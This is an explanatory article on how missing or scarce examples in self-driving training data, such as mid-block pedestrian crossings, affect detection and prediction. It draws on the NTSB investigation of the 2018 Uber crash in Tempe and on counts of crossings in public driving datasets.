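# Missing Behaviours in Self-Driving Training Data: What Happens When No Labelled Example Exists

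## How driving systems learn from labelled examples, and how a behaviour can be missing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Its developers collect recordings of traffic, mark each one with the answer the system should learn, such as "pedestrian, crossing", and adjust a model until its answers match the marks, rather than describing by hand what a pedestrian looks like. A piece of sensor data marked this way is a labelled example. Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) reviewed 45 public driving datasets in *Is it Safe to Drive?* and noted that driving models learned mostly from labelled examples, and so needed plenty of representative data.

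That dependence creates coverage gaps, which are situations that occur on the road but have no examples, or almost none, in the data that developers use to train or test the system. The usual example is jaywalking, which here means crossing a road away from a crosswalk, whether or not local law forbids it. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was crossing this way in Tempe, Arizona. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, while many American states and cities fine people for it. Habits also vary by place, so recordings from one city are a poor guide to how often people jaywalk in another.

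### One pedestrian, step by step

A driving system has to respond when a person standing at the kerb halfway along a block is about to cross in front of the vehicle. For more than two decades, the dominant design for such systems was a pipeline of separate modules, each passing its result to the next (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

The driving system first senses its surroundings. Waymo's robotaxis use cameras to detect colour and read signs, lidar (which bounces laser pulses off surfaces) to measure three-dimensional shape, and radar, which works through rain, fog and dust, to measure speed, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). At this stage the person is a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser points.

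Perception turns the patch into an object. Detection finds that something is there and outputs a few numbers for the position and size of a box around it. Classification picks a category for the contents. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* that a classifier chooses from predefined categories, so somebody chose the list before training began. Tracking then links the boxes from one moment to the next, which gives the system a record of the person's past positions and an estimate of their velocity.

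Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. For the person at the kerb, it estimates the probability that they will step into the road. Planning uses that probability to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. If the probability is near zero, the planner is unlikely to slow the vehicle for them.

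A typical modern pipeline learns detection, classification and prediction from labelled examples. Engineers traditionally set the rest by hand: the planner's rules, the control software, and the format in which one module describes the world to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in early systems a programmer chose which facts that format would store about each object (for a vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on). Anything the programmer left out, such as which way a pedestrian's head was turned, never reached the later stages.

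End-to-end systems merge these steps to varying degrees. Some map a camera image straight to a driving action and skip perception and prediction, while others also learn tasks such as object detection, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the term shouldn't imply a lack of structure, because it means that developers train the parts together with the final driving behaviour as the goal. For example, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs explicit objects. A single component in that model both predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own path.

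Merging the steps changes what counts as a label. In imitation learning, the usual first stage of training for such systems, the label is whatever a human driver did with the wheel and pedals. Nobody has to write "crossing" on anything. But the recordings still have to include a person crossing mid-block and a driver responding, and Nebot and Berrio Perez name this as the method's limitation: the model can struggle where examples are sparse or absent. (They expect a second stage, using rewards and simulated rarities, to push past it.)

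### What training does with zero examples

Supervised training, meaning training from labelled examples, penalises a model for predictions that don't match the labels. Suppose a model outputs a probability $p$ that a given person will cross. A common penalty is $-\log p$ if the label is "crosses" and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is not. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) uses this penalty for crossing intent. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

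Suppose the data contain $n$ people waiting at the kerb away from any crosswalk, that $k$ of them cross, and that the model cannot tell them apart. The value of $p$ with the lowest average penalty is $k/n$. If one person in a thousand crosses, that value is 0.001. If none does, the penalty keeps falling as $p$ falls to zero. A real network's output approaches zero without quite reaching it, but no example in the data penalises a lower value.

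The step from no examples to one is therefore different in kind from the step from one to two. With a single crossing in the data, the answer "zero" carries an infinite penalty, so the model has to leave some room for the event. Engineers can also amplify an example once they have it. Yao and colleagues drew their training samples with weights, so that the scarcer class turned up as often as the common one. No weight helps a class with nothing in it. (Statisticians can put an upper limit on the rate of an event nobody has observed, but ordinary training doesn't calculate one.)

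This arithmetic assumes that the model treats people waiting mid-block as a separate group. Real networks apply the same internal numbers to every pedestrian, so what they learn at crosswalks also affects their predictions about people mid-block. A network might learn how a person looks just before stepping out, and could then do reasonably well on its first jaywalker. Or it might learn that people step out where there are painted stripes. Both lessons can fit the training data equally well. The model's response to a jaywalker then depends on assumptions built into its design, inputs and training procedure.

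Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) show in *Dash2Sim* how much those assumptions can matter, though with road works instead of pedestrians. They ran planners trained on a million scenarios of mostly ordinary driving in simulated work zones reconstructed from dashcam video. The three purely learned planners scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7 out of 100. The first made little progress, while the second had collisions in about half the scenes. A planner that followed hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored 57.5. The results show that planners trained on the same data can behave very differently on roads that don't resemble it, but they don't measure how a complete vehicle would perform, because every planner received perfect information about its surroundings.

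### How a crosswalk becomes a cue

A model can come to rely on crosswalk stripes without anyone intending it. Suppose that nearly every person labelled in the roadway is standing on a crosswalk. White stripes have high contrast and a regular shape, so a network can pick them up more easily than a small, dark, partly hidden human figure. A detector that raises its "pedestrian" score whenever stripes are present will get more of its training examples right, as long as empty crosswalks don't cause too many false detections. But it will give a person on bare asphalt a lower score than the same person on a crosswalk. Machine-learning researchers call a cue like the stripes a shortcut.

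Yao and colleagues found something similar in a later step, predicting whether a person means to cross. Using PIE, a dataset of six hours of street video, they compared a predictor that used only the person and the immediate surroundings with one that also used the positions of crosswalks, traffic lights, signs, transit stops and other road users. The extra inputs helped overall. The gap between the average score for people who meant to cross and for people who did not widened from 0.16 to 0.31 when crosswalks alone were added, and to 0.41 with all the extra inputs. For one person waiting at an intersection, the score for crossing rose from 0.75 to 0.95.

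In another case, two people were waiting to cross a street with no crosswalk, light or sign. The predictor gave a crossing score of 0.80 without the extra inputs, which was right, but the score fell to 0.31 with them. The authors attribute the drop to the lack of crossing infrastructure and to the fuller model giving more weight to two nearby cars than to the second person waiting at the kerb.

This is a single example from a 2021 model, chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It also doesn't show whether a detector would miss a jaywalker entirely, because the predictor started from boxes already drawn around people. But the mechanism is fairly clear, and it is awkward for developers because the input that caused the failure also improved the average score.

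### Three kinds of novelty

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are so unlike a model's training data that its accuracy on the training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on them. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) make this precise by defining a corner case as an observation $x$ with correct label $y$ such that $P(x, y) \approx 0$, where $P$ is the distribution of the training data. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a human would find the observation strange. An earlier scheme listed traffic jams as anomalies, but they are normal for a system that trained on them. Adding examples of a corner case to the training data therefore stops it being one.

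Developers can't add them all because there are so many kinds of rare situation, known as the long tail. Each kind is rare, but vehicles as a group meet such situations regularly.

Novelty on the road takes three forms, which call for different remedies. The first is an unknown kind of object, such as an animal for which the classifier has no category. The second is a known object with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a pedestrian in fog when all the training images came from clear days. The third is a known object behaving in an unfamiliar way. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which builds a catalogue of difficult scenarios, distinguishes an unknown object on the road from a pedestrian who suddenly runs in front of the car. But Huang and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "anomaly" for both a lion in the driving lane and irregular pedestrian behaviour.

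Jaywalking is hard to flag automatically because it is an unfamiliar behaviour. Any single frame shows an ordinary person on an ordinary road, and only the sequence is unusual. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks cases that unfold over a sequence of images as the most complex to detect. Schmidt and colleagues propose a method that examines one sample at a time, and they leave the temporal part to future work.

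They also note that a familiar object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object if the model depends on location, but isn't a corner case if the model doesn't. A detector that uses crosswalk stripes as a shortcut would fail to recognise a person doing something unfamiliar.

### Four places a behaviour can go missing

Sometimes a behaviour is missing because nobody recorded it, and more labelling can't help. PIE contains only footage shot in Toronto in clear weather, as *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes, so it doesn't show what people do on other cities' streets or in heavy snow.

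A behaviour can also be missing because the cameras recorded it but nobody labelled it. nuScenes, a widely used dataset with several kinds of sensor, has no labels for crossing and not crossing, according to *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026). A model can therefore train on footage of a jaywalker correctly labelled as a pedestrian and still learn nothing explicit about crossing. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) observes that the makers of nuScenes and similar datasets designed them mainly for perception and planning, not for studying pedestrians' intentions, which explains the omission. Gaps of this sort are the easiest to repair. For example, the original action labels in PIE and its predecessor JAAD distinguished only "standing" from "walking", but Yao and colleagues derived seven categories, including "waiting" and "going towards", from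 existing annotations.

A behaviour can also be present and correctly labelled but too rare to affect training much. *ARCANE-PedSynth* reports that crossing of any kind makes up under 10% of observed frames, and calls jaywalking severely underrepresented. If one example in ten thousand shows a jaywalker, that example counts for one ten-thousandth of the average penalty, so a model can get jaywalkers badly wrong and still score close to perfect overall. In one standard test on JAAD, a predictor that always answers "not crossing" is right 79% of the time.

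The last possibility is that the system's design has no way to represent the behaviour. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes a predictor that receives a person's movements and a code for which of four hand-drawn crossing zones the person is in. One zone is a marked crosswalk and the other three are informal crossing areas, so the designers considered jaywalking. Anyone outside all four zones gets a code of all zeros, so a person crossing elsewhere has the same code as a person walking along the pavement. The movement data may still reveal the crossing, but more footage won't make the code distinguish between the two.

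Designers also exclude situations on purpose, by defining an operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, time of day and road features. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the example of a low-speed shuttle whose ODD may include predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a motorway system may be restricted to dry, divided four-lane roads. The ODD determines which scenarios a vehicle may encounter, and so which ones its developers look for. A team building the motorway system could reasonably collect very few examples of pedestrians.

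However, *PCICF* (2025), a framework for identifying pedestrian crossings in recorded data, notes that a vehicle may meet pedestrians even on highways where the law doesn't permit them. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If someone is on foot in a motorway lane, the vehicle must first detect that person.

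## The 2018 Tempe crash and the claim that no jaywalkers were in the training data

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, when a self-driving test vehicle struck her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes her as the first pedestrian to die in such a collision. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own developmental automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

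The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), attributes the crash mostly to rules that engineers had designed into the system and to the people who were supposed to be supervising it. Since the crash, several writers have described it as a gap in the training data, claiming that the software could not recognise a jaywalker because Uber had trained it without any. The NTSB made no such finding.

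### From first detection to impact

The vehicle's sensors were working. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and about 10 feet out from the central median. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The vehicle's logs show that from then on the software kept changing its classification of her. In the table below, "other" means an object the software could not identify, and the left lane is the one next to the vehicle, which was in the right lane.

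| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
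| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the others follow approximately from the speeds that the vehicle recorded. (Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* has the investigators' earlier figures of about 6 seconds for the first detection and 1.3 for the emergency.)

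The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that to work, and the system registered an emergency.

Her movement was much simpler than it appears in the table. Judging by the lane widths, she covered roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. She entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and reached the vehicle's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. A straight line through her positions in the first two seconds would have led into the vehicle's path.

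### Why the software did not predict a crossing

Uber's software predicted an object's path by first assigning it a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history (its previously recorded positions).

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how the prediction failed. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history, and it couldn't work out a velocity from a single position. So when it changed Herzberg's class from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had a short tracking history again, but it now assigned her the usual goal for a vehicle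 and predicted that she would travel up the left lane. At 2.6 seconds it reclassified her as a bicycle and again predicted that she would stay where she was, then a tenth of a second later that she would travel up the left lane. None of these predicted paths entered the car's own path, so none triggered the brakes.

The software never assigned a goal to objects in the class "other" because it could not tell where an unidentified object was likely to go. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path, which is reasonable for a cardboard box but dangerous for a pedestrian.

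A separate rule for pedestrians gave no explicit goal to anyone who was not near a crosswalk, so the software did not include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from the person's observed velocity, as long as it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. This rule was the system's only specific provision for people away from crosswalks, and it never applied to Herzberg because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

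More footage of jaywalkers would not have supplied the missing goal, because the gap was in the system's design, as with the predictor that had four crossing zones. However, the rule about tracking history probably did more harm in this crash. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, it could have estimated that she was moving across the road even while it was unsure how to classify her.

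### When braking would still have worked

At 44 mph the vehicle was travelling at 19.7 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², or 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity). At a constant deceleration $a$, the distance needed to stop from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres.}$$

The software first placed Herzberg partly in the vehicle's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. The vehicle was then 28 metres from the point of impact, which by this formula alone was just enough distance to stop.

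But Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds. In that time the vehicle would travel $vt - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3 \approx 25$ metres, where $j$ is the jerk. It would then need about 16 metres more to stop, for a total of 41 metres. Under Uber's limits, braking therefore had to start roughly 2.2 seconds before impact.

The system had more than three seconds after first detecting Herzberg in which it could have stopped the vehicle. The software first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was still 50 metres away. A correct prediction of her path at that point would have been enough to stop in time, even with the wrong class.

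With 1.2 seconds and 22 metres left before impact, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software defined any such situation as an emergency and responded with what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. When it ended, the software was designed to apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. That was no longer possible, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

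The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber combined this with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, which left the operator as the only protection.

The lost second probably mattered less than the jerk limit. If the software had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its existing limits, the vehicle would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, and the same maximum deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These are rough calculations that assume the brakes follow the limits exactly. Tempe police found that the vehicle itself could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force at once.

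The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its system turned on. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also recreated the crash on a closed course, using a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

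### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including most of the last six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. When police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer in the vehicle could see a colleague standing with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

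The board also named several failures at Uber as contributing causes: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the footage. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had no standalone operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The board traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired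 by methamphetamine.

The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated that its system might fail to classify a person crossing mid-block and predict their path, and that Uber had not adequately managed this risk. Uber knew that people jaywalk and trained its operators to watch for them, partly by using motorised dummies on a closed course. But its software had no goal for jaywalking, and the company relied on a single operator to compensate.

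### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules that had failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit, and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

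The company put a second person back in each vehicle, installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. It reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. This is limited reassurance, because a vehicle at 25 mph needs only about 9 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so the software can wait much longer before it has to brake hard than it could at higher speeds.

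Uber also reran the crash in simulation with a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. The software then correctly predicted that she would cross into the vehicle's path, and it began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. But Uber ran this test itself, on a single event that it had already studied closely. The new version also included changes beyond those that the NTSB listed, so the result can't show which changes prevented the simulated crash.

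### Were jaywalkers missing from the training data?

Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020), discussed the crash in a 2023 episode of the podcast The Closed Session, *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'*. He said that the NTSB report "seemed to heavily imply" that the training data had no pictures of jaywalkers. He argued that the system therefore only ever expected to encounter a person at a crosswalk.

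This reading comes from the NTSB's statement that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Taken literally, this means the lack of a crosswalk contributed to both the wrong classification and the wrong path prediction. A classifier that had learned to rely on crosswalk stripes to recognise pedestrians would fail in this way.

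But the sentence is about the system's design, and the design rule that the investigators then describe concerns the goals the system assigned to pedestrians. The final report states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The software was also designed to predict a mid-block crossing from velocity, which makes sense only if it could sometimes recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published shortly before the final report, makes a stronger version of the claim, which this evidence counts against, that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

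Other accounts disagree about what was missing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the vehicle to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The claim about reacting is fair, but the claim about recognising is doubtful. *What if AI makes us move in the wrong direction?*, an Irish Times article about Christian's book, attributed the failure to training instead. Neither NTSB document describes the training set, so neither confirms or rules out that explanation.

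The two explanations also cover different parts of the failure. The design rules explain why the system, as its classification kept changing, detected her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross. They don't explain why the classification kept changing or never settled on "pedestrian". Missing examples could explain that, but so could the difficulty of the scene. Lidar returns are sparse at 100 metres, and a person walking beside a bicycle forms a shape with features of two classes. If examples were missing, they may have been of people pushing bicycles rather than of jaywalkers, since a person pushing a bicycle looks much the same on a crosswalk as off one.

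Some evidence counts against the literal claim. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their cameras recorded continually. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving (the analysis section of the investigators' report says "occasionally"). It would be surprising if Uber's recordings contained none. But a recording isn't a labelled example, and nothing published shows whether Uber labelled these jaywalkers or trained on them. Uber's account of how it mined its data for pedestrian crossings dates from 2020, two years after the crash.

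Uber's simulation gives the training explanation a little support. The new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres. A new goal for pedestrians doesn't obviously explain this, because the software assigns goals after it has classified an object, so some part of perception had probably improved too. Uber had changed how the system combined data from its sensors, and the NTSB mentions advances in the software for detecting pedestrians and bicycles, but doesn't say whether these came from new training data.

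*Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) reports a more direct test, though on different software. The researchers trained two camera-based detectors, YOLO and MobileNet, on real images, with and without simulated ones, and ran them on the public video of the crash. Both detected the pedestrian in earlier frames when trained with the simulated images. This suggests more examples can help a detector with a scene like this one. But Herzberg is visible in the forward-facing footage for only about the last two seconds, and Uber's radar and lidar had detected her more than three seconds before that. Earlier detection by a camera would not have fixed how Uber's software handled the detections it already had.

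Christian's second argument fits the evidence better. Uber's software was built to decide what an object was before deciding whether to avoid it, even though it should brake for either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Christian attributed this to training that penalised wrong categories. The NTSB doesn't say what penalty Uber used, and later stages of the system did use the categories, each of which led to a wrong predicted path. But the software clearly depended on them too heavily. One way to reduce that dependence is class-agnostic detection, which registers that something occupies space or moves without classifying it.

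Uber's training records could show what data the classifier had learned from, and a trial might have made them public. But prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) calls the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions about civil liability for such systems.

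## What driving datasets leave out, and the errors that follow

Uber never published the data it used to train its classifier, so nobody outside the company can count the jaywalkers in it. Researchers can count jaywalkers in public datasets, which universities and some companies use to train and compare models. The counts suggest that crossings away from crosswalks are scarce in these datasets but rarely absent. It is much harder to show how many errors this scarcity causes, because the people and behaviours that datasets leave out are often hard to detect or predict for other reasons too.

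### Counting crossings away from crosswalks

Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, searched four public datasets for people crossing mid-block. The table gives their counts and the size and location of the main datasets. A "candidate" is a person whose recorded movements look like a mid-block crossing but might be something else.

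| Dataset | Location | Size | Crossing labels | Crossings away from a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | Mostly Kremenchuk, Ukraine | 346 short clips; 2,786 pedestrians | For 686 people | Labels allow a count |
| PIE | Toronto | About 6 hours; 1,842 pedestrians | Yes | 47 |
| IDD-PeD | Urban India | Over 5,000 pedestrians, from over 100 hours | Yes | Labels allow a count |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours; 8,143 pedestrians | No | 200 candidates |
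| Waymo Open Dataset | Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco | About 11 hours; 23,056 pedestrians | No | 55 candidates |
| Lyft Level 5 | Palo Alto | 2.5 hours | No | 0 |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 250,000 recordings of 11 seconds | No | Needs tracks and maps |

PIE was the easiest to search because its labels record whether each person crossed and what kind of crossing it was. Kalatian and Farooq counted 517 people who crossed, 47 of them mid-block without a signal. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* gives the total who crossed as 519.

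The other three datasets the researchers searched had no crossing labels, so they filtered the tracks of everyone the sensors had detected. To pass, a person had to be walking in front of the car, within 50 metres of it and at a steep angle to its path, and had to appear on both its left and its right during the clip. The car also had to be driving roughly straight, because someone walking along the pavement can appear on both sides of a turning car. In the Waymo data, filters like these reduced 23,056 pedestrians to 55. In the Lyft data, the filters left 20, but the researchers watched the video and found that none was jaywalking. In nuScenes, the filters left 200, some of whom were in car parks or private driveways.

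These figures could be too high or too low. None of the filters checks for a crosswalk, and the Waymo release had no map at the time, so some of the 55 may have been on a crosswalk, walking past a car waiting at a red light. But the filters would have dropped a jaywalker who was still on one side of the car when a 20-second clip ended.

JAAD labels whether each clip shows a designated crossing (one with stripes or a signal). Counting those labels would be a poor way to estimate how often people jaywalk, because the clips aren't a random sample of traffic. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos chose them from about 240 hours of driving to show how varied the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians can be (*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, 2016). York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* lists 82,032 frames, or about 46 minutes of video at 30 frames per second.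 The variety is also limited, since 276 of the 346 clips come from just one of the five cities, Kremenchuk.

IDD-PeD's "jaywalking" label means crossing illegally, for example against a signal, so it can apply to someone on a crosswalk. Separate labels record whether the scene was mid-block and whether it had a crosswalk or signal. A researcher could combine them to count crossings away from crosswalks more accurately.

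The large general datasets are harder still. *Snapshot* (2024), which describes a model for predicting pedestrians' paths, names nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as the most popular sources for that task in traffic. All three supply each person's track and a map, but no label for crossing, so anyone counting jaywalkers has to infer them from where the tracks run relative to the mapped crosswalks. (The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a separate and much larger release than the one that Kalatian and Farooq searched.)

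The 47 crossings in PIE are about 9% of all its crossings, which isn't obviously too low. In *Pedestrian Safety and Traffic Operations Around Near-Side Versus Far-Side Transit Stops* (2024), researchers in Utah recorded 2,611 people at street corners with transit stops, and 82 of them (3%) crossed mid-block. Watching corners probably misses many mid-block crossings, so the true share may be higher. Still, PIE's main problem seems to be the small number of examples rather than their proportion.

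Having so few examples makes testing unreliable as well as training. If a developer sets aside 30% of the 47 crossings for testing, the test contains 14. If a model fails on 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 5% to 51%. Two models could therefore differ greatly in how well they handle jaywalkers and still get the same score.

### Why the gaps arise

Many gaps come from where and when people drove the recording vehicles. In *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety*, Xu and Wang (2025) report that children make up 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE and 1.4% in TITAN, a Tokyo dataset. That is about 17 children in PIE and 120 in TITAN. Xu and Wang suggest that children are often in school when researchers film, and that older people go out on foot less.

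They also suspect labelling errors. Age is hard to judge from a distance, so annotators may default to "adult" when they can't tell. Some of the missing children may be in the data, labelled as adults.

Driving datasets also contain extremely few wheelchair users and people on scooters or other small personal vehicles. Xu and Wang cite research showing that pedestrians who use wheelchairs are 36% more likely than other pedestrians to be killed by a vehicle.

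Other gaps arise because a dataset's makers were studying a different question. PIE's makers wanted to study whether people intend to cross, so *PCICF* had to reorganise and relabel 21,327 of PIE's frames to classify crossings by the number of people and their direction. TITAN has detailed labels for pedestrians' actions, but *ARCANE-PedSynth* notes that it was not designed for predicting whether someone will cross. The same paper also lists sudden dashes and pauses in the middle of the road as severely underrepresented. Such behaviour is rare in any recording, and staging it in real traffic would be dangerous.

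Researchers also leave a lot of existing data unused. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets, covering nearly 50 countries. Citations, which they admit are an imperfect measure of use, go overwhelmingly to a few of these datasets. The most widely used are nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and KITTI, a 2012 dataset from around Karlsruhe in Germany. JAAD and PIE remain the most popular for predicting crossings, according to *TrajFusionNet*.

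Yoo and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Smaller datasets are hard to find, their formats are incompatible, and their download links break after students graduate or grants end. Researchers also find it easier to publish results on a well-known benchmark. Companies have started releasing broader collections, such as Waymo's WOD-E2E, a selection of rare situations, and NVIDIA's recordings from 25 countries. But a behaviour can be missing from most published models' training data even though somebody has recorded and labelled it.

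### Errors in detection

Xu and Wang cite two studies, by Hirota and colleagues and by Kogure and colleagues, which found that leading detectors miss children more often than adults.

A lower detection rate for children doesn't by itself show that missing examples are the cause. Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and a detector might miss them more often even if it had trained on equal numbers of both. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare detection rates for children and adults who appear equally tall in the image, or retrain the detector with more images of children and see whether the difference shrinks.

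Evidence about unfamiliar appearance is weaker. Yoo and colleagues ran SAM3, a general model that outlines objects in images, on driving scenes containing things that are scarce in the standard datasets. It failed to outline several of them, including emergency vehicles with a distinctive regional look. They also ran Alpamayo 1.5, an end-to-end driving model, on recordings from India and northern Europe without first training it on either dataset. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most.

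These are selected examples, reported without an error rate. The researchers also didn't compare either model with a version trained on similar scenes. Missing data could plausibly explain the failures, but bad weather and crowded streets are difficult for any model.

### Errors in prediction

Crossing predictors do much worse on IDD-PeD than on PIE. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* compares the predictors by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. PCPA, the best of eight predictors on IDD-PeD, scored 0.86 on PIE, 0.79 on JAAD and 0.71 on IDD-PeD. MaskPCPA, which also uses information about the whole scene, matched PCPA on PIE but scored only 0.61 on IDD-PeD.

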